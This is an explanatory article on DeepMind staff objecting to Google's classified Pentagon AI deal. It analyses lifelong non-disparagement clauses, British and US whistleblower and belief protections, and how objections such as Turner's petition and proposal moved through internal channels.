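The deterrent is also stronger than the expected cost suggests. She could afford to lose £2,000, but losing £600,000 might mean losing her home. The chance of that is only 1 in 500, but many people would pay far more than the expected cost to avoid it, for the same reason that they insure their houses.

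The real chance of a lawsuit may be much lower than 1%. Suing an engineer for objecting to military AI would bring Google very bad publicity and make it harder to recruit researchers. Liguori has criticised the company in several interviews, and there are no reports that it has sued her. She told Ette Media that people's "perception of the boundaries" differs from "the real boundaries", and she may well be right. But people stay quiet because of the risk they perceive, and Jornal 24 Horas reports that researchers fear being sued even though British law protects whistleblowers.

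The clause deters some people more than others. Someone who believes their employer is complicit in genocide may value speaking out at far more than £500, but someone with milder doubts about a contract's oversight terms probably won't. The public may therefore hear mostly from the most committed critics, while moderates who might have been more persuasive stay silent.

### Three ways to lift the ban

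Google has said that it won't sue former employees who criticize it, and it has deleted the clause from new contracts. It has not signed a release freeing everyone who already agreed to the clause.

A statement that the company won't sue can make people more willing to speak out. In the example above, if it persuaded the researcher that the chance of a lawsuit was 0.1% instead of 1%, her expected cost would fall to £200 and she would publish. The statement may also have some legal force. Under the English doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court can stop a company from going back on a clear promise not to enforce a contract if someone has relied on it. A former employee who spoke out after hearing the executive's assurance would have a reasonable defence.

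But she would have to make that defence in court, which is the expense she wanted to avoid. Google might argue that the executive's words were too vague or didn't cover what she had said. It could probably also withdraw the promise for future criticism by giving reasonable notice. The clause binds her for life, while the executive who gave the assurance might leave next year. Spider's Web points out that promising not to use a term is different from removing it from a signed contract.

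Deleting the term from new contracts gives new staff more certainty, because they never make the promise. It doesn't help their colleagues, whose existing contracts remain unchanged, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Two engineers on the same team can have different rights after they leave, depending on when Google hired them. The longer-serving engineer has fewer rights, despite being more likely to know how the company's policies on military work have changed. However, that engineer can point to the deletion as evidence that Google doesn't think it needs the restriction.

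A signed release would remove the most uncertainty. Google could send each current and former employee a short release that ends their duty not to criticise the company after leaving and confirms that it won't sue over past criticism. If Google signed the release as a deed, a formal document in English law, it would be binding even though the employee gave nothing in return. Some uncertainty would remain, because former employees would still have to keep Google's secrets and avoid libel, and a badly drafted release might omit a related company or contain exceptions.

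If Google really doesn't intend to enforce the clause, it could release people from it with little more than paperwork. Its failure to offer this is hard to explain, though the reasons could be innocent. Its lawyers may be reluctant to reopen many individual contracts, or they may want to keep a remedy against a former employee who runs a malicious campaign. In the second case, the assurance would have unstated exceptions, which is what staff worry about.

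### How OpenAI undid its exit agreements

OpenAI faced a similar dispute in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that the agreement forbade them to mention that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity he stood to lose was most of his family's net worth.

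OpenAI's arrangement was harsher than what is known of DeepMind's. Employees leaving OpenAI faced a large and immediate loss if they didn't sign, while DeepMind's staff agreed to their clause when they took the job and face only a possible lawsuit if they break it. DeepMind's staff could also discuss the clause with each other, which is how so many of them learned they had the same one.

OpenAI backed down within about a week of the Vox report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit paperwork and wrote to former employees to release them from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. The case shows that an AI company can quickly release people from old agreements when it wants to. But OpenAI was under much more pressure, because the threat to take away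 earned pay had angered its staff and embarrassed Altman.

### What current employees may say

The executive's assurance covers only criticism that people make after they leave Google. A current employee who criticises the classified deal in a newspaper can still face discipline for breaking their contract, and is more likely to be dismissed than sued. Google apparently tolerated Kirsch's public criticism, but that does not give his colleagues permission to do the same.

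As reported, the assurance doesn't clearly protect former employees from claims over what they said before they left, such as Liguori's comments to Bloomberg. It also doesn't yet protect someone who has resigned but is still serving notice. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quotes Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who went on to lead AI work at Microsoft. He said DeepMind employees contacted him every week to ask how to escape their notice periods and their noncompetes (terms that stop people from joining a competitor). Google defended those contracts as standard.

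Google has a fair case for restricting what current staff say in public. It pays them to help carry out its decisions, and customers might reasonably hesitate to rely on a product that its own engineers attack in the press. Readers also tend to give insiders extra credit, but Spider's Web cautions that an employee who criticises the company is not automatically impartial and may misjudge a risk or lack the full business context. Many employers outside the technology industry expect similar restraint, and an employee who can't accept it is free to leave.

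This argument is much weaker for former employees, who no longer draw a salary or carry out Google's decisions. Confidentiality clauses and libel law still protect the company from leaked secrets and damaging falsehoods, so the lifelong ban mainly adds a restriction on opinions and facts that are already public. Google seems to have accepted this for new staff, whose contracts restrict criticism only while they work there.

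Even among current staff, loyalty has a drawback when the subject is the safety of powerful AI, because few people outside the laboratories know enough to criticise it well. The staff's demand would only partly solve this. If Google gave every existing employee the same terms as new hires, the two people who spoke to the Post could criticise the company after resigning, but they would still be breaking their contracts if they did so while employed there.

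## Which objections the law protects

British law gives an engineer in DeepMind's London office no general right to criticise Google and keep the job. It protects some kinds of speech under separate statutes, each with its own test. The best-known protection is for whistleblowers. Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, an employer may not dismiss or otherwise punish a worker for making a protected disclosure, so the engineer's protection under the Act depends on whether a statement counts as one.

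### The British test for whistleblowing

To be protected, a worker has to disclose information, not just express a view. In *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal discussed the example of a hospital worker. She gives information if she tells a manager that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks, but saying only that "you are not complying with Health and Safety requirements" is too general. The court asked whether a statement was specific enough to be capable of showing wrongdoing, so an allegation can qualify if it contains enough facts. Context can also help. The general statement would qualify if she made it while gesturing at needles left lying around the ward.

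The information must also tend to show at least one kind of wrongdoing on a statutory list. The list covers criminal offences, breaches of legal obligations, miscarriages of justice, dangers to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage, sexual harassment and the deliberate concealment of any of these. It doesn't include conduct that is merely unethical. The wrongdoer doesn't have to be the employer, and the wrongdoing can happen in any country and fall under any country's law. A London engineer could therefore make a protected disclosure about the Pentagon breaking American law.

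The law can protect a worker who is mistaken. According to a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), someone who reports a colleague for theft may still be protected even if the colleague had permission to take the money. But the belief needs objective grounds, and an unsubstantiated rumour is not enough. If the worker is warning about something that has not happened yet, it must be "more probable than not" that it will.

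She must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Old Square Chambers' *Chesterton Global Limited and another v Mohamed Nurmohamed* summarises the leading case, in which an estate agency director said that his employer had misstated its costs by £2 million to £3 million, affecting the commission of more than 100 managers. The Court of Appeal accepted that a dispute about pay could meet the test. It told tribunals to consider how many people the wrongdoing affected, how seriously, whether it was deliberate and who did it. A report about a faulty military system would probably pass easily. The public interest need not be the worker's main motive, so an engineer who reports a danger partly because she hates the contract can still qualify.

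Finally, she has to tell the right person. Her employer is the simplest choice, and she can also tell a lawyer while seeking legal advice. She can go to an official regulator if the matter is within its remit and she reasonably believes that what she reports is substantially true.

If she meets the test, the law protects her from her first day and after she leaves, and a tribunal can award unlimited compensation. But the British government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers* (2026) states that employers have no legal duty to act on a disclosure, so Google could decline to investigate and carry on with the contract.

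### Newspapers and contract terms

A worker who goes to a newspaper or posts on social media must meet stricter conditions. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. She also needs one of four grounds for going outside the usual routes:

- She has already told her employer or a regulator substantially the same thing.
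- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she tells either of them.
- She reasonably believes that her employer will hide or destroy the evidence, and no regulator covers the matter.
- The wrongdoing is exceptionally serious.

The stricter conditions make sense because a mistaken report to a manager usually does little damage, while one in a newspaper can permanently ruin a reputation or expose a secret. Reporting internally first also gives the employer a chance to fix the problem.

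Fear of retaliation carries some legal weight under one of the four grounds. An engineer who went straight to the press could cite the colleague who lost a job after handing out flyers. But she would have to show that she reasonably believed Google would punish her, not just that it might. Google could respond by citing its policy against retaliation and the critics who kept their jobs.

Under the 1996 Act, a contract term has no legal force to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. This rule applies to the non-disparagement clause in DeepMind contracts as well as to confidentiality clauses. The non-disparagement clause may still bar criticism that is not a protected disclosure.

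### Four things a DeepMind employee might say

Suppose an engineer tells her manager that in last month's tests Gemini mistook ambulances for military vehicles in 8 of 100 images, and that the team left this out of its report to the Pentagon. The law would probably protect her, because she has given her employer specific facts that suggest a danger to life. If she had said only that Gemini was unsafe for military use, she would be in the same position as the hospital worker with the vague complaint.

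Google's lawyers might argue that the model endangers nobody while it is still in testing, and that future harm is not more probable than not. Her lawyers could answer that the law only requires that people are likely to be endangered, not that they are likely to be harmed. A system that misidentifies 8% of ambulances may endanger their crews even if most of them come to no harm. The distinction matters for AI safety more broadly, because many researchers worry about disasters they think are unlikely. The fact that the team hid the result helps her only if the result itself points to a danger or a breach. Hiding that a model writes clumsy logistics reports would not be enough, unless Google had a legal duty to disclose it.

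A second employee might point out that the classified deal gives Google no veto over how the Pentagon uses its AI. Axios reported that Alex Turner did so publicly in April, posting that Google "can't veto usage". This is information, but it probably doesn't qualify for protection, because a company may lawfully sell a product without keeping a veto over its use. The employee would need further facts, for instance that the Pentagon was using Gemini illegally and that Google knew.

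Lawyers would disagree more about a claim that Google is helping to commit atrocities. According to Foxglove, the dismissed DeepMind engineer claims to have been warning that Google was failing to meet a legal obligation to prevent genocide under international law. Google could argue that this duty binds states rather than companies, but the claim might survive that argument because a worker can reasonably but mistakenly believe that a legal obligation exists. Assisting genocide is also a crime under British law, which might give the engineer's lawyers a stronger argument.

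The engineer may have more trouble over the choice of audience. Emails to managers are disclosures to the employer, but a tribunal might decide that flyers handed to colleagues are not, and apply the stricter conditions to them. Google also disputes that it dismissed the engineer. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*, the engineer denies resigning and says Google concluded otherwise after meetings with a manager.

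A third employee might say they are ashamed of the company, as Andreas Kirsch did. This is an opinion, and whistleblowing law does not protect it, however sincere it is or whoever hears it. Adding a reason could help only if the reason contains facts that point to wrongdoing, such as "because we hid the ambulance results." The reason "because we work for the military" would not meet that requirement.

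A fourth might leak the contract to a newspaper. This is probably the riskiest of the four and among the least likely to qualify for protection. The known terms describe a lawful agreement, so publishing them would not tend to show wrongdoing. An unknown clause might, but the leaker would still have to show that going to a newspaper was reasonable, and a tribunal would consider whether the leak broke a duty of confidentiality Google owed to the Pentagon.

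The contract's full details are also reportedly classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. A disclosure doesn't qualify for protection if the worker commits an offence by making it. Britain's Official Secrets Act mainly protects British government information, but American espionage law could apply to a leak. Lawyers could disagree about whether a foreign offence counts, because the 1996 Act expressly includes foreign law when it defines wrongdoing but not when it excludes criminal disclosures. Whistleblowing law also protects only the disclosure, not what the worker did to obtain the evidence. Lewis Silkin gives the example of an employee who hacked into a computer system to prove that it was insecure. The hacking was not part of his disclosure.

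The law could still protect employees who report some secrets about military contracts. Breese recounts that in October 2025, leaked documents indicated that Google and Amazon had agreed to tip off the Israeli government with a secret code if a foreign authority ordered them to hand over Israeli data. Google has denied evading its legal obligations. But an employee who found such an arrangement and told a manager would have specific information pointing to a possible breach of the law, even if the arrangement later turned out to be lawful.

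### Moral objections as beliefs

The Equality Act 2010 protects workers from discrimination because of a philosophical belief, and it suits moral objections better than whistleblowing law does. Tribunals decide which beliefs qualify using criteria from *Grainger v Nicholson*, a 2009 case about an employee's belief in man-made climate change. The worker must genuinely hold the belief, and it must be a belief rather than an opinion based on the information currently available. It must also concern a weighty aspect of human life, be serious and coherent, and be compatible with human dignity and the rights of others.

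Moral convictions are more likely to meet these criteria than factual objections, which are more likely to count as whistleblowing. Sofia Liguori's conviction that she should not help to kill people looks like a belief about how to live. Kirsch's complaint about Google's weak oversight looks more like a judgement based on current information, which he might change if the contract changed. The dismissed engineer is claiming protection for both belief and whistleblowing.

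Two recent cases help such claims. In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal ruled for Kristie Higgs, a school employee dismissed over Facebook posts about the teaching of gender fluidity and same-sex marriage. The barrister Sammour (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Employment Appeal Tribunal also upheld findings in favour of David Miller, a professor whom the University of Bristol dismissed in 2021. Those findings were that his anti-Zionist beliefs were protected and that his dismissal was discriminatory. According to Brick Court Chambers' *EAT upholds finding that University Professor's anti-Zionist belief protected* (2026), the ruling shows more broadly that the law may protect people who express political beliefs at work, including controversial ones about Israel and Palestine.

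An employer can't punish someone merely for holding a belief it dislikes, but it can respond proportionately to an objectionable way of expressing one, according to Burness Paull's *Dealing with protected beliefs*. The Miller ruling doesn't cover every anti-Zionist belief or rule out dismissing someone who holds one, according to The Jerusalem Post. The tribunal in the DeepMind case may therefore have to decide whether losing a job was a proportionate response to how the engineer protested. A protected belief also doesn't automatically entitle an engineer to refuse military work, since Google could try to justify assigning it.

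### Objecting through a union

British law also forbids employers to punish workers for joining an independent union, or for taking part in its activities outside working hours or at times the employer has agreed to. This applies whether or not the employer recognises the union. A DeepMind engineer who attends a union meeting about the classified deal after work should therefore be protected, even if what she says there is purely moral. She has much less protection if she says the same things on her own, because not everything a union member says counts as union activity.

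Strikes are harder to protect, because a union is generally safe from being sued for organising one only if it concerns a trade dispute, meaning one mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup Final to South Africa in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested that it could have become one if the staff had asked for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts. By the same reasoning, a strike by DeepMind staff for a right to refuse military projects would be more likely to be protected than one to make Google cancel the classified deal.

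### What the Employment Rights Act 2025 changes

The *Employment Rights Act 2025* makes only modest changes to whistleblowing law. According to the government's factsheet, on 6 April 2026 the Act added sexual harassment to the list of wrongdoing that workers are protected for reporting. Workers could already report it under another heading, such as health and safety, so the change mainly adds certainty. The Act also restricts non-disclosure agreements in cases of harassment and discrimination. That measure is expected to take effect in 2027, according to CMS's *Discrimination and harassment changes*. Neither change gives staff a new right to criticise military contracts.

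The Act's changes to ordinary unfair dismissal may help moral objectors more. An employer must have a fair reason and follow a reasonable procedure to dismiss a qualifying employee, whatever the employee believes or has disclosed. Employees currently qualify after two years. On 1 January 2027, the period is due to fall to six months and the cap on compensation to end. A DeepMind engineer with six months' service could then challenge a dismissal over her views without proving that she was a whistleblower. Google could still win if it showed that she had broken a reasonable rule and that dismissal was a reasonable response.

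### California and federal law

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union, though it excludes supervisors. The action must concern their interests as employees. A group demand for the right to decline weapons work might qualify, but a letter about which governments Google should sell to is less likely to. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets that attacked their station's programmes but didn't mention their labour dispute with it.

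California's general whistleblower law protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of a law or regulation. They can report to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the law doesn't give the same protection to employees who tell a newspaper. California also forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities. That might help someone who campaigns against military AI in their own time, although Google would probably argue that it may discipline staff for attacking its business.

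SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers large developers such as Google. Its whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer working on electricity grids would probably fall outside them. Covered employees may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or an appropriate person inside the company that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk".

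The law defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
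- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

The law doesn't count risks from lawful activity by the federal government, even if a lawful military operation killed far more than 50 people. That excludes most of what worries critics of the classified deal.

An older federal statute may be more useful to the engineer with the ambulance results. It protects employees of defence contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or a violation of law related to a defence contract. They can report to Congress, an inspector general or a manager responsible for investigating, among others. The statute exempts some intelligence work, and whether it covers the classified deal may depend on the legal form of Google's agreement. It would do little for the employee who complains about the missing veto or the one who is ashamed, and it would not protect someone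 who leaked the contract to a newspaper.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill specifically for AI workers introduced in Congress in May 2025, would protect those who report substantial and specific dangers from AI to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. It was still a proposal when Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections* described it in January 2026, and there are no reports that it has passed since. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

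### Dissent about lawful work

Most of these laws protect people who report wrongdoing or danger, but much of the dissent at DeepMind is about lawful work. Liguori told Biddle that she did not want to help build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". Governments may lawfully buy such technology, and Google's compliance with every rule would not answer her objection. She would have to rely on belief or union protection, or on the general law of unfair dismissal.

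The wording of the classified deal widens this gap. Breaking a contract can count as breaching a legal obligation. If the Pentagon had made a binding promise not to use Gemini for autonomous weapons, an engineer who saw it doing so could have reported a breach. But if legal experts are right that the deal's wording on such weapons isn't binding, the engineer would have no such breach to report.

There is a reasonable case for leaving lawful work out of whistleblowing law. A tribunal can judge whether a worker had grounds to suspect a crime, but it is badly placed to decide which lawful defence contracts are immoral. Companies would also struggle to operate if any employee could campaign against their customers without being disciplined. The case is weaker where the law has not kept up with what AI can do. An engineer might discover that the government was using Gemini to build profiles of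 millions of Americans from data it had bought. That could be the mass surveillance the signatories of the April letter feared, but if it was lawful, she might have no wrongdoing to report.

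## How objections travelled inside the company

An engineer who objects to lawful work gets little help from the law, but she can still try to change the company's decision from inside. According to the BBC report that Slashdot excerpted, Google said its channels let staff raise "any concerns", "ranging from business ethics to misconduct". Whether such a channel is useful to her depends on whether she can use it without punishment, whether someone with authority over the matter answers, and whether the answer can change the decision.

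A channel for raising objections can pass one test and fail the others. A suggestion box is safe to use even if nobody opens it. If a chief executive replies warmly to every email, but only after signing the contract, staff can object safely and be heard, but they can't influence the decision to sign. Whether a channel can influence decisions is the hardest test to apply, because a rejected objection doesn't prove that the channel could never have worked. It helps to ask whether the objection arrived before the decision, whether the person who received it had the power to act, and whether similar objections have ever succeeded.

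### The helpline and the Code of Conduct

Under Google's published Code of Conduct, an employee can raise a concern with a manager, a human resources representative or the Ethics & Business Integrity office. The Alphabet Helpline takes reports of suspected violations of the law, the Code or any other Google policy. Someone who suspects misconduct by the chief executive or another very senior manager can also send a letter, anonymously if they wish, to the audit committee of Alphabet's board.

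Google built these channels mainly for reporting misconduct. Alphabet titles the helpline's web page "Reporting Misconduct at Alphabet", and the Code's rule against retaliation protects people who report or help investigate "a possible violation of our Code, policies, or the law". An employee who thinks Google should not sell Gemini to the Pentagon isn't alleging any such violation. The Code ends by urging staff to "speak up" about anything they think "isn't right", which would include a moral objection, but its rule against retaliation covers less than that.

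The 2025 rewrite of the AI Principles probably made the helpline less useful to employees who objected to military work. Before then, the Principles ruled out weapons, so an employee could report a contract as a breach of company policy. A complaint that managers misjudged a contract's benefits and risks is much harder to present as a violation.

DeepMind described broader arrangements for safety concerns when it answered a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) sets out the answers from several AI companies. DeepMind said its policies cover credible safety concerns even where nobody has broken a specific rule, discrepancies between the company's public claims and its internal practices, and pressure to suppress safety concerns. It also said that it acknowledges reports within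 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that staff may go to a regulator if it misses those deadlines. OpenAI reported no deadlines.

These are the company's own multiple-choice answers, and outsiders can't check most of them. DeepMind said its whistleblowing policy was public and linked to the Code, which contains none of those deadlines. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) concluded that DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy.

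Two of the answers are also hard to reconcile. DeepMind said its policy broadly protects people who take a serious concern to outside parties, including accredited journalists, if internal channels fail or they reasonably fear retaliation. But it also said its agreements contain clauses limiting public disclosure, which could deter people from revealing AI risks. DeepMind gave the second answer about a year before the Washington Post reported on the lifelong ban on criticism. The question also covered confidentiality clauses, so the answer did not specifically admit to the ban.

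The engineer with the unreported ambulance results therefore seems to have somewhere to report the problem. But neither the Code nor the survey answers describe a procedure for someone who objects to the contract itself. That person would not know who has to consider the objection, by when, or whether they have to give reasons. Alex Turner had to work out for himself how to raise his objection.

### Turner's approach to the executives

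Turner gives his account in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He is a party to the dispute, and he doesn't quote anyone's private words without permission. He warns readers that they can't verify his descriptions of private exchanges and should weigh his account accordingly. He is the only source for who stopped replying, but other parts of his account have outside support. The New York Times reported on his petition, and the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune agreed that Google never clearly told staff about the deal.

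The campaign began over a different customer, the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees American immigration enforcement. In January 2026 the department's officers killed at least two people, and Turner wanted Google to stop selling it cloud services. He doubted that petitions or sit-ins would work on executives who had seen them before. He guessed that Google could ignore the loss of 100 research engineers, but not the loss of a few people it would struggle to replace.

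On 9 February Turner wrote to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had publicly criticised the immigration authorities. Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis (who then ran DeepMind) and Thomas Kurian (the head of Google Cloud). Turner asked all three to end the work, including sales made through other contractors. None replied. The email didn't mention Pentagon work, so their silence is weak evidence of how they treat objections to it.

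He turned his attention to the Pentagon in late February, when it gave Anthropic an ultimatum to drop its limits on military use. On 26 February he asked colleagues in DeepMind's current events channel how they could make sure the AI Principles held up under the same pressure. He knew some senior people read the channel, so he could make arguments there that would have seemed presumptuous in a direct message. He also wanted colleagues to see that they were not alone in their discomfort. Some later hinted there that they would leave if Google signed.

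A channel like this can weaken a chilling effect even if no executive answers, because people who thought they were alone find out how many others agree. But managers can also see who the critics are. The Code allows Google to monitor communications on its systems where there is a business need, such as investigating suspected misconduct. Many large employers reserve similar powers, but the rule gives some basis for Liguori's feeling of being watched.

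### The petition to Jeff Dean

Turner next wrote a petition to Dean, and about 250 people in DeepMind and Google's research division signed it within a day or two. He chose Dean over Pichai because he thought Dean was one of the few people able and inclined to oppose a deal, and he wanted Dean to know that colleagues would back him. The signatories asked Dean to do "everything in your power" to stop any agreement that crossed their red lines on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

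They had already softened their demands. According to the New York Times, they wrote in a footnote that many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of people anywhere in the world, but had left this out of the letter to improve its chances. Turner came to regret giving up part of what they wanted before any negotiation had started.

In early March, Dean publicly signed the court brief supporting Anthropic after Turner and others asked him to. Turner also sent memos urging Google's lawyers to file a brief on the company's behalf. Google didn't file one, though Microsoft did.

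The brief seems to have affected the Pentagon more than Google. The New York Times reported on 18 March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because it had dropped a military contract after the 2018 protests. The employees' signatures on the brief added to that worry. If the Pentagon feared that Google would back out again, staff had some influence over the deal without persuading any executives, but not enough to prevent it.

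Senior managers kept telling Turner that the leadership shared his concerns and would not accept "all lawful use" terms. He wrote a memo predicting that the leadership would accept them, citing Google's large government business, its exposure to antitrust cases and its record of complying when less was at stake. He says he failed to persuade the managers. They may well have believed what they told him, since Google had not yet signed. But the decision was not theirs to make, and colleagues who believed their reassurance had no reason to keep objecting.

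Turner and Dean had lunch in Mountain View on 17 March. Turner suggested that Dean lead a new body to review military contracts, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner otherwise keeps the conversation private. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because such a threat should have produced at least one binding limit in the contract. This inference is shaky, since Dean could have argued hard and lost, or Pichai could have preferred losing Dean to fighting the government.

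### The 25-page proposal

Turner took holiday to write a counteroffer that Google could make to the Pentagon. Its first standard barred the military from using Google's AI in systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack. This standard exempted defences against incoming munitions and allowed logistics and much intelligence analysis. The second standard barred using the AI to turn bulk data into intelligence about anyone who was not already a specific subject of investigation. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask for the legal memoranda explaining why its intended uses were lawful, then decline any use that did not meet both standards.

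The proposal also called for a seven-person body, appointed by the chief scientist, to review such decisions. Two seats would go to the Cloud business, which sells to governments. Any delay the body caused could last no more than 10 days. Its advice would be private and executives could overrule it, but they would have to disclose any overruling in a yearly report to all AI staff. This would have given objections to military contracts a definite recipient and a deadline, both of which Turner's own objection lacked.

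An unnamed expert on the law of using AI in warfare told Turner that the draft was "actually pretty good" and suggested improvements. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused the terms, so he was in effect asking Google to walk away and risk the treatment that Anthropic received.

After a week of trying to pass the document up through managers, Turner sent it directly to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior members of DeepMind's policy staff evaluate it. Turner sent it to them and heard nothing. When he reminded them a few days later, one referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed excited by the proposal but told him to expect no answer for months.

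Turner feared they didn't have months, because in January the Pentagon had given its AI contractors 180 days, until 8 July, to accept "any lawful use" terms. He went back to the senior staff, and one asked him to keep them updated. He replied that they could decide that Hassabis didn't need to see the proposal again, but asked them to make that decision explicitly. He also offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but they didn't reply.

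Google signed the deal on 27 April, 26 days after Turner wrote to Hassabis. Turner found out at 11:45 p.m. from a group on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, because Google had not announced the deal internally.

Turner allows that there may have been a legitimate complication. The policy staff may have known about negotiations they couldn't discuss with a research scientist, thought his draft unusable, or simply been busy. Any of these would explain why they didn't adopt the proposal, but none would have stopped them from sending a two-line refusal. Hassabis did better than most of the people Turner approached, since he replied and told Turner whom to ask. But Turner reports no sign that Hassabis checked whether the policy staff had done the evaluation, and without a check they could easily ignore his instruction.

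### Liguori's requests to her own team

Liguori started much lower in the company, with her immediate colleagues. She worked in DeepMind's Impact Accelerator, a team that looks for beneficial uses of AI such as detecting pathogens and making crops more resilient. Soon after returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote her teammates a letter. According to Breese, whose publication saw it, she asked how they could "do AI for good, and not even talk about Project Nimbus". She reminded them that the team was "full of mothers" and described watching the war in Gaza with a new baby.

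A senior manager refused to discuss Nimbus in a team meeting. Breese was asking for a conversation, which the team could have had even without power over the cloud contract. The manager might reasonably have wanted to keep to the team's own work, but Breese's account doesn't mention an offer to put her in touch with someone responsible for the contract.

Google had also enforced its rules on language in 2023, about two years before it deleted her posts containing the word "genocide". It looked into an email about Gaza from an employee who was circulating a petition against Nimbus. A spokesperson told The Intercept (2023) that dozens of employees had reported the email for its language, and that sharing the petition was not the problem. The spokesperson declined to say which policy the language broke.

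Rules like these are defensible, because people have to work together and some colleagues will find an accusation of genocide hurtful or false. But Liguori was objecting to what she saw as Google's complicity in genocide, and she could hardly have told colleagues that without using the word, though she could have complained about civilian deaths in milder terms.

Staff may also have struggled to raise objections at company-wide meetings. Zelda Montes, a former Google employee, told Middle East Eye that questions about Nimbus "would get moderated out or avoided" in internal chat and at all-hands meetings. Fortune reported that in April 2024, the week of the sit-ins, Pichai warned staff in a blog post not to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics" at work. Selling AI to an army is a business decision that employees might expect to discuss, but it is also a political issue, so they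 had to guess whether his warning covered their questions.

### The letters from staff

Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, around 5% of the laboratory's workforce, had also written to the leadership together in a letter dated 16 May 2024, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. They argued that the military contracts violated Google's own AI rules, TIME reported.

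Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, did respond to this letter at a staff meeting that June, saying that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Google kept the contracts, however, and about eight months later it removed the ban on those uses from its Principles. Several hundred employees then signed the petition to restore the ban, again without success. An engineer who had helped organise the petition later left Google. Foxglove calls this an unlawful dismissal, but according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Google concluded that the engineer had resigned, which the engineer denies. If Google did dismiss the engineer over the campaign, organisers may face a greater risk than people who only sign.

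The April 2026 letter to Pichai had more signatures, over 600, including Liguori's and Turner's. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". Turner thought that refusing all classified work was the wrong place to draw the line, but he signed because he preferred it to no line at all.

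Google signed the deal on the day staff sent the letter, so probably no one considered their arguments properly first. The signatories could have written earlier, as press reports had suggested for weeks that a deal was close. But Google could also have told staff that it was negotiating and when it expected to decide.

The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, according to the researcher who spoke to Nolan. The closest thing to a reply was an internal memo about "responsible AI" and military partnerships, which did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement. The researcher said some colleagues didn't know about the letter.

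### Why Google changed course on Maven and the drones

Staff had raised similar objections successfully in 2018, when Google's leaders initially defended Project Maven and then gave in to them. Later that year Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, a decision Turner attributes to the company's new AI Principles.

The 2018 protest against Maven was much larger relative to the company than the 2026 protest. Alphabet had roughly 85,000 employees in early 2018, so the 4,600 signatures on the Maven petition came from about 5% of staff. The 1,000 or so signatures on the 2026 letter came from about 0.5% of a workforce more than twice as large. Opposition probably fell by less than the share of signatures did, since many people had not heard of the later letter.

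Organising had also become harder. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google responded to that protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She also said that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers' bargaining power. Google may have had ordinary reasons for closing the lists, but their loss would still make the next protest harder to organise.

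The Maven contract was easier to give up because it had a visible military purpose and an end date, so Google could finish the work and leave. By April 2026, several competitors had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the government had shown through its treatment of Anthropic what it might do to a company that refused. Even a protest as large as the one in 2018 might have failed in those conditions.

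Google's withdrawal from the drone contest shows that it could still turn down military work in 2026. Its entry to the $100 million prize challenge was successful, but on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, Google told the government it was dropping out. *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes Bloomberg, which saw records that mention an internal ethics review before the decision. Officially, Google cited a lack of "resourcing".

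The review seems able to change a decision, but there is no public evidence that an employee's objection prompted it, and managers may also have had commercial reasons to withdraw. The withdrawal is better evidence that Google can stop a project when it examines a specific use than that it listens to critics.

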